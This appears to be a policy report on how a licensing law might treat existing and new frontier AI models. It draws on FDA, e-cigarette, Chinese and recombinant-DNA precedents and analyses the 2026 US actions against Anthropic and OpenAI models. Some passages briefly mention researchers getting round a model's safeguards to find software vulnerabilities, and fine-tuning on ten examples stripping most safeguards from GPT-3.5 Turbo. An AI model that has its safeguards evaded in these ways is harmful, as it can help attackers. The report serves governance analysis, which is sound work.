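| In little or no use | 44 | 4 | 39 | 1 |
| Probably suited to a lower-risk class | 31 | 23 | 1 | 7 |
| Other types in use | 27 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Unreasonably high risk | 15 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 117 | 45 | 53 | 19 |

The FDA made most of its progress on devices that hardly anyone used, where it mattered least. These accounted for 39 of the 53 types that had come to need full approval. Of the 73 types in wider use, only 14 had moved to full approval and 18 were still on the easier route, including four that the FDA had put in its most dangerous group.

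The cost of reviewing devices under the stricter route explains part of the delay. In 2005 the FDA spent about $870,000 to review a device for full approval, nearly 48 times the roughly $18,200 it spent on an equivalence check. When GAO asked for a timetable, officials said they would deal with the matter as resources and priorities allowed.

Between October 2002 and September 2007 the FDA cleared 228 high-risk devices through the easier route. Its own databases listed two-thirds of them as implantable, life-sustaining or of significant risk. Twenty were metal-on-metal hip joints, which belonged to the most dangerous group of 1994. In 2010 DePuy recalled its ASR metal hips, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. Full approval would have required better evidence first, though it might not have caught the problem, because a hip can take years to fail.

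The exemption had some benefits. The FDA moved 45 of the 117 types to a lower-risk class, so requiring full approval for all of them in 1976 would have wasted a lot of effort. Devices on the easier route were still checked, and a third of the high-risk ones submitted during those five years did not get through. An AI model exempt from a licence duty might not be checked at all.

After GAO's report, the FDA began working through 26 remaining types. It aimed to finish by the second quarter of 2015, but GAO later recorded that it took until December 2019. That was 43 years after the original law and 24 years after the deadline Congress set.

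### E-cigarettes: a deadline that moved three times

The Tobacco Control Act of 2009 exempts tobacco products that were on sale on 15 February 2007 from FDA review before marketing. Very few e-cigarettes are that old, so when the FDA's "deeming rule" extended the Act to e-cigarettes on 8 August 2016, nearly every one on sale needed an authorisation it did not have. The FDA temporarily let products already on sale stay on the market. Their makers had until August 2018 to apply, and the FDA would then allow another year for its review. Products launched after the rule took effect needed authorisation first.

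In 2017 the FDA moved the deadline to August 2022 and removed the limit on how long a product could stay on sale during review. *Deeming Rule Litigation*, a page by the American Cancer Society's campaigning arm, ACS CAN, describes this as an indefinite delay. Health groups sued in March 2018, and a federal court in Maryland ruled in 2019 that the FDA had exceeded its authority.

The FDA warned the judge, Paul Grimm, against a short new deadline. It expected between 5,424 and 6,764 applications, and feared that a sudden cut-off would clear e-cigarettes from the market and send former smokers back to cigarettes, according to CSP Daily News. Grimm was more worried that the industry would otherwise "raise every roadblock it can and take every available dilatory measure" (quoted by ACS CAN). He gave manufacturers ten months to apply, until 12 May 2020, and gave the FDA a further year to decide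 (American Thoracic Society, *Court Orders E-Cigarette Makers to Submit Products for FDA Review*, 2019).

The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland (2020) then delayed the deadline by 120 days, to 9 September 2020, because of the pandemic. Sixteen days before the new date, manufacturers, shops and trade associations petitioned for another 180 days. The American Lung Association's *Comments in Opposition to August 24, 2020 Citizen Petition* (2020) urged the government to refuse. The deadline was not extended again.

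More than 500 companies submitted applications covering over 6.5 million products. The FDA's forecast counted applications, and one application can cover many products, so the forecast can't be compared directly with the number of products. A single company accounted for about 4.5 million products, mostly bottles of liquid in different flavours, strengths and sizes. The FDA refused to consider that company's application because it was incomplete. Applications are easy to multiply when the law counts every variant as a separate product, and an AI law that required an application for every fine-tuned copy of a model could attract a similarly large number.

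The court's order let products stay on sale for up to a year while the FDA reviewed a timely application. In 2021 a federal office that represents small businesses asked to extend that limit, according to the American Lung Association's *Opposition to SBA Advocacy Office Request for Extension of Court-Ordered One-Year Limit* (2021). When the year ended, the FDA had dealt with over 93% of the products but not the biggest brands. It authorised its first e-cigarette that October. In its *Revised Remedial Order* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland required the agency to report regularly on the best-selling brands.

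Products still under review after September 2021 had lost their legal protection, but the FDA mostly let them stay on sale. Juul is the best-known example. The FDA refused it authorisation in June 2022, suspended that refusal within weeks and authorised it in July 2025. By then, Juul had been on sale for almost nine years since the deeming rule and nearly five years since the application deadline.

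The 2016 cut-off also discouraged improvements, because it was legally simpler to keep selling the old design. A manufacturer that changed its product after that date had, in principle, made a new product that needed authorisation before sale, even if the change made the battery safer.

### How AI laws treat older models

The EU's exemption for existing models is closer to a long extension. Developers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the AI Act, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 111*. The 2026 amendments seem to have left that date unchanged, based on the text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. A developer that released a model on 1 August 2025 therefore got two more years to comply than one that released a model a day later.

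The Act's rules are looser for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools. A system on sale before the high-risk duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, so an unchanged one can stay exempt indefinitely. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design is unchanged. Because the amended text ties the cut-off to the date the duties begin, the EU's postponement of those duties also gave companies another 16 months to put exempt hiring tools on the market.

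The *Responsible Advanced AI Act*, a model licensing bill published in 2024 by the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, would have required separate permits for hardware, training, possession of model weights and deployment. Section 8(c)(1) contained a grandfather clause for existing systems, according to thezvi's *RTFB*, a reading of the bill. Developers would have needed new permits for a new model or a substantial change to an old one.

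That exemption would have added little risk. The best models on sale in spring 2024 were far weaker than today's, and most customers have since switched to newer ones. The same clause in a law passed in 2027 would exempt models whose makers have already had to report agents breaking into other companies' computers. An exemption that was harmless in an early draft can become dangerous if the bill takes three years to pass and nobody reviews it.

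The group's second attempt, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, would require independent auditors to check a frontier system before its developer could get a deployment permit. The Center for AI Policy's announcement (2025) lists exemptions for developers that spend less than $1 billion on training and for narrow AI, but none for existing systems. That suggests the group had dropped the grandfather clause, though a short announcement could easily omit a transitional rule.

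### When an updated model becomes a new one

The scope of an exemption for existing models depends on how the law defines a model. Developers change their products often, and a company that wants to avoid a licence could call its next release an update of an exempt model.

American lawmakers have mostly left the boundary vague. New York requires a transparency report for each new frontier model and each "substantially modified" version of an old one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would let officials set the criteria for a substantial modification in rules written after enactment, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. That delay is tolerable when a modification only triggers another report, but a developer who could lose an exemption needs the definition before the cut-off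 date.

A definition that is too broad also causes trouble. The 2024 model bill required a new training permit if a developer wanted to add "features" that its original permit had not covered. Even a button for clearing the chat history might count, according to an AI model that thezvi used to help interpret the bill.

The most obvious measure is the amount of extra training. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat an outside company that modifies a model as the developer of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold is easy to check but very high for large models. If the original took 3 × 10^26 operations, the company could use up to 10^26 to modify it without being treated as the developer of a new model. That is ten times the amount at which the EU presumes a model belongs in its most advanced group.

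The guidelines count a developer's further training of its own model as part of the same model's life. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* explains that, in the easy cases, the 2027 date applies if the original and modified versions both went on sale before August 2025, and doesn't apply if both went on sale afterwards. A developer that kept training a July 2025 model into 2026 could argue that the 2027 date still applies to the result.

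Compute alone is a poor measure of how much a model has changed, as reinforcement learning shows. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems and is rewarded for good answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used it to turn its V3 base model into the reasoning model R1. DeepSeek put the cost at about $294,000, roughly 5% of the $5.6 million it reported for training V3. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for school students, the standard V3 model scored about 39% and R1 about 80%. Under a rule that disregarded changes using less than a third of the original compute, R1 would have counted as the same model as V3.

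Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples, can change a model's safety for even less. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on ten examples, at a cost of under $0.20, could remove most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A developer can also connect an old model to new tools, such as a command line or a payment system, or let a hundred copies work together, without changing its weights.

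American courts have faced a similar problem with power stations. The Clean Air Act exempted existing plants from some pollution controls until their owners modified them. Duke Energy rebuilt parts of its old coal plants so that they could run for more hours a day, and argued that this was not a modification because emissions per hour had not risen. In *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* (2007) the Supreme Court held that regulators could look at emissions per year. Giving an old model new tools is rather like running an old plant for longer hours, since each stays largely the same but can do much more harm.

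A better test would be based on the original training compute, the model's measured abilities and what the model is allowed to do. The table compares this test with the one-third rule for some typical changes.

| Change to an exempt model | One-third compute rule | Compute, abilities and access |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper, compressed copy with the same abilities | Same model | Same model |
| Fine-tuning that removes refusals | Same model | New model |
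| Reinforcement learning that doubles a key test score | Same model if the training is cheap | New model |
| Access to a command line or payment system | Same model | New model |
| Fix for a security flaw | Same model | Same model |

The comparison should always be with the version on sale at the cut-off date. If the law compared each update only with the last one, a developer could make 20 updates that each raised a test score by 4%, all safely below a 5% limit, and finish with a score

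1.04^20 ≈ 2.2

times the original. Medical devices drifted in much the same way. To prevent this, a developer claiming the exemption should have to deposit a secured copy of the original model, or at least keep one that officials can test.

Some AI proposals deliberately compare new models with existing ones. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a commentary on the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, describes a draft under which a developer could claim an exemption before training if its new model would be strictly weaker than certain existing ones. This is sensible as long as the older model is safe, but if nobody has tested that model, the comparison is very weak evidence that the new one is safe.

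The law must also specify who loses the exemption when an outside company modifies an exempt model. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), a draft statute by Dean Ball, treats whoever fine-tunes or substantially modifies a model's weights as the developer of the new model. This seems fair to the original developer, which cannot control what others do with published weights. But the rule could bring thousands of small businesses under the licence duty, so a licensing law would need to exclude minor changes.

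### Exempting a model, a training run or a company

| The law exempts | What escapes review | Easiest way to abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| A model on sale | The version on sale at the cut-off date | Call its successor an update |
| A training run in progress | One more model, probably the developer's best | Start a run just before the cut-off date and keep extending it |
| A company | Everything the company ever makes | Buy an exempt company |

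Exempting companies makes little sense in frontier AI, because there are so few firms at the frontier that the exemption would cover almost the whole industry. The licence duty would then apply mainly to the next firm to catch up, which would have to pay for reviews that its established competitors could skip permanently.

Exempting a single model is much safer, because its developer would soon need a licence for the next one. The advantage to incumbents is also smaller, although a developer with an exempt model could keep earning money from it while a newcomer waited for its first licence.

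A training run in progress is the most difficult case. Stopping it halfway could waste months of computing on expensive chips, and its developer has earned nothing from it yet, so the fairness argument for an exemption is strong. But the finished model may be more capable than anything on sale. The law could let the developer complete the run but require a licence before anyone uses or releases the model. This would protect the investment in training without guaranteeing that the developer can sell the model.

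Even this limited exemption must define what counts as a training run. Otherwise, a developer could start ten small runs the day before the cut-off date and expand whichever looked most promising. Developers should have to register each run's planned compute, data centre and expected finishing date before the bill becomes law, and the exemption should cover only the registered compute. Officials could check the plan against chip orders and electricity contracts, which are hard to fake afterwards.

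### Ending the exemption

A sunset date ends an exemption even if the model never changes. Old device types kept their exemption until the FDA acted, so every delay by the FDA prolonged it. A licensing law should instead end the exemption automatically on a fixed date unless the regulator has approved the model. This gives the developer a reason to press for a decision.

An automatic end date can fail too, as it did with e-cigarettes. The one-year limit expired, but the FDA did not want to remove popular products it had not finished reviewing. A regulator of frontier models would face the same pressure over any exempt model with many business customers. It should review the most widely used and most capable exempt models first, even if many minor ones are still in the queue when the date arrives.

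The EU's two-year period seems too long for frontier models. At Google's 2026 pace, a developer could go through three generations in that time. Ending the exemption one year after the licence duty begins would match the limit suggested for interim permission and still spare the regulator some work. If the law exempted 12 old models and their developers retired nine within the year, the regulator would have to review only three.

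The duty to secure or destroy the weights of a model refused a licence should also cover a retired model. Otherwise the developer could keep using it in-house without a review. The exemption should end early if the model changes substantially or causes a serious incident. Security fixes should not end it, provided the developer reports them and the model's abilities stay about the same, because that would punish a company for repairing its product, as the rules for e-cigarettes did.

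When the exemption expires, the regulator cannot recall weights already published, but it can still order the developer to stop distributing them and forbid companies from offering the model as a commercial service.

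## Holding back new models until they are approved

Interim permission and exemptions let existing models keep running, but neither covers a new model that a developer finishes before the regulator can decide applications. The government can let the developer release the model under lighter supervision or impose a standstill, a rule that an activity must stop until someone can approve it. In June 2026 the US government imposed something close to a standstill without a licensing law.

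### When a standstill is reasonable

A standstill holds back safe models along with dangerous ones, because nobody has examined either. That is hard to justify unless a single bad release could do grave harm. The wait must also be short and have a known end date, and developers need an office to apply to and a test that a good model can pass. Waiting a month for a regulator that is about to open is a nuisance, but if no regulator is in prospect, the same rule amounts to a ban. S. 2938, read literally, would impose such a ban by accident.

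A standstill is therefore a poor way to cover a long start-up period. If the regulator needs 18 months to get ready, a model finished in month 1 would wait 17 months, and by then few customers would want it. A standstill suits the last few weeks before the regulator opens, or an emergency caused by a sudden new danger.

The effects of a hold depend heavily on which activity it stops. Halting release disrupts the least, because no customer depends on the model yet and the developer can keep testing and repairing it. But the model still exists, so someone can steal it and the developer can use it in-house.

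Halting training deals with those risks too. A developer can save a half-trained model and resume later, but its expensive chips may sit idle in the meantime. Officials would also have to judge the model before it is finished, which makes it hard to say what evidence they should require before training resumes.

Withdrawing a released model is hardest on the public, since businesses may have built products on it, so a government should have evidence about that particular model before ordering a withdrawal. But a brief halt on new releases can reasonably apply to every model above a threshold.

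### What happened in the United States in 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce Department imposes export controls; Anthropic withdraws both models |
| 26 June | Selected US organisations regain Mythos 5; OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to selected partners |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |
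| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 3 August | White House says its review framework is complete but does not publish it |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary accord |
| 3 December | Officials and the six companies set dates for audits and internal controls |

The executive order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. A developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Under section 3(c), none of this can be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

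Ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence anyway, under export law. Anthropic had just released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few organisations for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

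On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model without a licence. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The licence requirement applied "until further notice", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

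Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Lutnick let a list of US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, after Fable had been offline for 19 days.

OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to a milder restriction, after two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. The reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public 13 days after the limited release.

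When Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had given its approval, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted". By the official's account, OpenAI had chosen to wait. OpenAI had said it limited the release at the government's request, and it argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default.

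The White House finished its framework on time in August and briefed the leading companies on it, but did not publish it. The order had classified the tests and the threshold, but not the framework. An official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found the framework still unpublished on 10 September, and Conner found the same on 13 October. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

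In the accord of 29 September, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). On 3 December they agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and to aim for a first board review by the same date, CNA reported. None of these commitments covers how a developer gets a new model through a government review.

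### The security case and its critics

The administration was worried about a real danger. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable was the same model behind filters, so anyone who completely defeated the filters would have gained much of that ability. The risk intelligence firm RANE (2026) reports that the Amazon findings made the White House worry about China's access. For GPT-5.6, officials wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026).

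Congress had given officials no power designed for holding back models, and waiting for one would have left Fable on sale. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House hearing in July that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). The reviews may also have made the models safer. Sam Altman said in an interview, without giving details, that OpenAI made "many changes" during its talks with officials (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*).

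The evidence against Fable looks weak, however. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it also says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the shutdown denied attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

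Some critics accept that the government sometimes has to act. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that one administration decides in secret which models may be released and who gets them early. Officials could give a new model to one party's campaign before an election and withhold it from the other's. They were already in court with Anthropic over the Defense Department's attempt to label the company a supply chain risk, so an outsider can't easily rule out a grudge.

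*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, expects the arrangement to be more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's approach. Some of the best evidence for the critics came from Kessler at the July hearing. Asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its best product for 19 days may not regard the next request as voluntary.

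The security case justified a brief halt while officials tested the models, but it doesn't explain why developers still had no published rules five months after the first shutdown.

### The missing machinery and what it cost

| Part of the machinery | Position in June 2026 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Export rules stretched to cover online use of a model | A customer sued within 11 days |
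| Threshold | Not yet set, and due to be classified | Developers could not be sure which models counted |
| Test for approval | None published | Companies negotiated their own changes |
| Time limit | None | Nobody could plan for the end of the restriction |
| Appeal | Only the ordinary courts | Anthropic negotiated instead |
| Testers | CAISI's small staff | They tested both companies' models |
| Money | Existing budgets | No new funds for the extra work |

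The legal basis was especially weak. Since 2009, the Commerce Department had advised that using software over the internet was not an export if the customer did not receive the code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a pending bill would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have this power. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but restricted foreign users everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that the directive's legal backing was novel and uncertain.

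Anthropic lost sales at the worst time. If a frontier model earns most of its money in its first 16 weeks, or 112 days, the shutdown took up

19 ÷ 112 ≈ 17%

of that period, beginning on the model's fourth day. OpenAI lost less, because it had not yet sold GPT-5.6 to anyone when the restriction began.

Users also suffered. Anthropic had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and businesses that relied on it had no warning. The customer that sued had employees in Canada. The loss also set back the cyber defences of US allies, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). After Fable returned, its new filter blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

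The government took on legal and political risks. If a court rejects its reading of export law, officials may not be able to use the same power against a more dangerous model. Because the White House denies granting permission, it will be hard to hold anyone responsible if a model does serious harm after officials have reviewed it.

The framework may also put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Semafor pointed out that companies outside the August briefing may have to decide whether to join a scheme whose terms they haven't seen. The framework seems to exempt models with published weights from review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) states the complaint in its title.

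Even a review that works as planned could take longer than 30 days. The period in the executive order ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, not to the public. A full review followed by a preview as long as GPT-5.6's would delay public release by

30 + 13 = 43 days

after the developer hands over the model. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, so most of that time would be a real delay.

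De Mooy thinks pre-release review is reasonable in principle, but wants it to have a time limit, a written decision and an appeal to another government authority. Officials could have drafted all three requirements in the eight weeks they spent on the framework, without revealing any classified test.

### China's wait for approval in 2023

China published interim rules for generative AI on 13 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. They required a company whose service could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the service to the public. The rules did not cover models that a company used only for research or in-house.

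Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but let in only invited users until 31 August, when it opened the service to everyone. Several other companies, including Baichuan, SenseTime and Zhipu, launched theirs at about the same time. These launches followed the first approvals, which came 16 days after the rules took effect and seven weeks after they were published. Baidu waited more than five months in total because companies had held back while the rules were still in draft.

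The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 500 by the autumn of 2025, so the procedure did not become a general ban on Chinese chatbots. But it favoured domestic companies, because foreign services such as ChatGPT never became available to the Chinese public.

A technical standard from February 2024 sets out what a company must check before it applies. It lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of people's rights. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and must try at least 1,000 of them on the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

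That standard appeared six months after the first approvals, so officials had decided the first applications using rough criteria. This helped the early applicants but left others unsure what was required. An employee of one AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear, and that the process had taken months.

The Chinese case is good evidence that a government can open an approval procedure within weeks of imposing a duty. It is much weaker evidence about testing for grave dangers, because the published pass marks mostly concern the text a chatbot produces, and checking a thousand answers for forbidden opinions is far easier than finding out whether a model can break into a bank's computer systems.

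### The recombinant DNA pause

Geneticists once held back some of their own experiments, although no law required it. By 1974 they could join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, and some feared creating a new disease by accident. That July, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would combine bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer.

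The letter also proposed an international meeting and asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines. The strictest part of the pause lasted only about seven months, until about 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could go ahead, with precautions matched to the risk. Those precautions served as interim rules until the NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter.

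The Asilomar rules also relied on something that did not exist yet. For some experiments, they called for weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The scientists had expected that making a suitable strain would take weeks, but Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, needed about a year.

Berg later recalled that everyone observed the pause. The field was small, and its leading researchers had signed the letter, giving up experiments of their own. Most American laboratories depended on NIH grants. The pause covered a narrow set of experiments, so scientists could do other work. They also knew that a meeting would review the pause within months. Many feared that an accident would bring lawsuits or much stricter legislation.

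Compliance became less certain when researchers had more to gain. In 1977, when several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

Like the geneticists of 1974, frontier developers are few and know one another well, but they have far more money at stake and no common source of grants. A voluntary standstill might last a few weeks if all the companies expected to resume on the same day, but a government would need a law to make it last longer.

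### Competitors abroad

The usual objection is that foreign companies, especially Chinese ones, will catch up while American models are held back. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in August senators were already linking unclear US rules to the threat from cheap Chinese AI.

How much a standstill helps rivals depends on whether it stops training or only release. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of its closest foreign rival. If a law delays the developer's release by one month, the developer can keep training, so its technical lead stays at about six months, although the rival may win some customers. If a law instead stops the developer's training for a year while the rival continues at the same pace, the developer ends up six months behind.

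A short delay in release might even slow some competitors, because they can't distil a model until they can use it. In distillation, a company sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.

The objection is more persuasive for cyber defence. If attackers obtain a comparable model from abroad, a standstill leaves banks and hospitals without the best tool for finding their own weaknesses. Early access for defenders reduces this problem, and the US government used it for Mythos and GPT-5.6. About 100 organisations had such access by August, according to De Mooy, but the government had published no criteria for choosing them. A standstill law should set criteria for early access and apply to foreign companies that sell their models in the country. It could do little about foreign models with published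 weights.

### Use inside the company

A halt on releases still lets the developer use a new model itself. This is a serious gap, because a model can be involved in harm before its release, as an unreleased OpenAI model was in the hack of Hugging Face in July. The developer can also use the model to speed up its research, so by the end of the standstill the developer may have a much more powerful model than the one the regulator was going to test.

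The August framework is reportedly meant to deal with this by keeping the model under review in a high-security environment, where the developer logs access and limits its own employees' use. But the framework is voluntary, so a company that relied on its new model for research could decline to submit it.

A complete ban on in-house use would go too far, because somebody has to repair the model. The June directive initially barred Anthropic's foreign employees, including any who might have worked on the faulty safeguard, from both models. A better rule would let named staff test and fix the model but forbid them to connect it to outside systems or use it to develop its successor. Officials would need an evaluator inside the company to check this, so the interim measures should be in place before the standstill begins.

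### A standstill without an end

A temporary halt on approvals can last for years, as it did in the European Union. The EU stopped approving new genetically modified crops in autumn 1998. In June 1999 five governments said they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing the crops. Each government could say it was only waiting for better rules, so none had to defend a ban. The EU granted no more approvals until May 2004, although it had a functioning approval law throughout. A World Trade Organization panel later found that the EU had caused undue delay.

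An AI standstill could continue indefinitely too, because there will always be a better test to wait for. The statute should therefore set an end date and allow an extension only by a new vote. A court might also object to an unlimited wait if it regarded releasing a model as speech.

Legislators must also decide what happens if the regulator still isn't ready on that day. De Mooy would let the developer release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons. This seems right for a standstill, because nobody has found fault with the model and the developer may have no decision to appeal. The developer could then release the model on the same conditions as interim permission, while an official kept the power to stop a particular model in an emergency. Once a regulator is working, however, a missed deadline should count as refusal.

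Sixty days looks like a sensible maximum for the hold. Anthropic repaired Fable's safeguards and got the controls lifted in under three weeks, and the executive order allows 30 days for a review. Sixty days would therefore leave time for one failed test and a repair. It would be too short for an investigation as thorough as the one METR spent 11 weeks on at Anthropic, so officials would look for obvious dangers and still need to do a full licence review later.

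## A worked schedule from enactment to full enforcement

A short hold on new models works only if the regulator opens roughly on time. The schedule below uses illustrative figures to put all the steps on one calendar for an invented country with 20 frontier models already in use. As in the earlier backlog example, developers submit 24 new models a year, a review takes 1,500 hours and an assessor works 1,600 hours a year.

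### The calendar

| Month | Step | Test to pass | Who certifies | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Registration and incident reporting begin | Officials answer a practice report at night | State auditor | Developers report to an existing security agency |
| 3 | Head appointed | Somebody holds the post with full powers | Parliament | A deputy named in the statute takes over |
| 9 | Trial run | Testers find a planted flaw | Outside scientists | Officials change the tests and repeat the run |
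| 12 | Rules final, applications open | Standards, form and appeal body are ready | State auditor | The application deadline moves, but the duty date does not |
| 15 | Existing developers' deadline | Application is complete | Regulator | Ten working days to add what is missing, then wind down by month 24 |
| 15 | Assessors start on the backlog | At least 48 are in post | State auditor | Regulator borrows staff |
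| 21 | Existing cases decided | All 20 have written decisions | State auditor | Undecided models get interim permission from month 24 |
| 24 | Licence duty and its penalties begin | Every registered model has a published status | Regulator | No fine until the company has been told its status |

Incident reporting can start on the first day only if the statute itself defines an incident. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a close reading of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, cites as a warning the cybersecurity reporting law that Congress passed for critical infrastructure in 2022. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report.

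The channel for reporting incidents can be late too. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026), the predecessor of the FRONTIER Act, gave officials 180 days to set one up. But it required developers to notify a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of any incident that posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That duty could work from the first day because law enforcement agencies already exist.

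Officials hire staff and write the rules at the same time, between months 3 and 12. They publish draft rules in month 6 and take comments for two months. The trial run in month 9 shows whether the tests work and how long a review takes, while there is still time to change both.

The state auditor signs half of the certificates, including those for the rules and the staff, so that the regulator doesn't certify its own readiness. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from a US advocacy group, would similarly let private assessors take over examinations only after an official had certified, against fixed criteria, that there were enough of them. In the invented country, the licence duty starts on a fixed date whether or not the certificates are signed, so withholding one can delay applications but cannot cancel the law.

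With 60 assessors, the regulator decides the existing cases by month 21, three months before the duty begins. With 30, the backlog lasts until month 45. If the regulator assesses new models first, 14 existing models would still be waiting in month 24 and six in month 36. The suggested one-year limit on interim permission runs out in month 36, so the regulator would have to extend it by name for each of those six.

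The test requires 48 assessors because that is the smallest number that can clear the backlog in the nine months between the application deadline and the start of the duty. At an illustrative cost of $300,000 a year each, going from 30 assessors to 60 would add $9 million a year and end the backlog two years sooner. Spending on this scale is plausible, since the June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the US testing centre.

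### Where each company stands

| | Months 0–12 | Months 12–24 | From month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing developer | Lawful if registered | Lawful; must apply by month 15 to qualify for interim permission | Licensed, on interim permission, or winding down |
| New entrant | May release a model after registering and giving 30 days' notice | May release a model after also applying for a licence | Needs a licence before release, but may train and test |
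| Company in the middle of a training run | Registers the planned compute and carries on | Same | May finish the registered run, but needs a licence to release or use the model |

An existing developer that launches another model before month 24 follows the new entrant's rules for that model. This creates a loophole, because a company could release a model in month 23, apply the same day and claim interim permission. The statute should give interim permission only to models whose applications were complete by month 22. A developer could still launch later, knowing it might have to withdraw the model within weeks.

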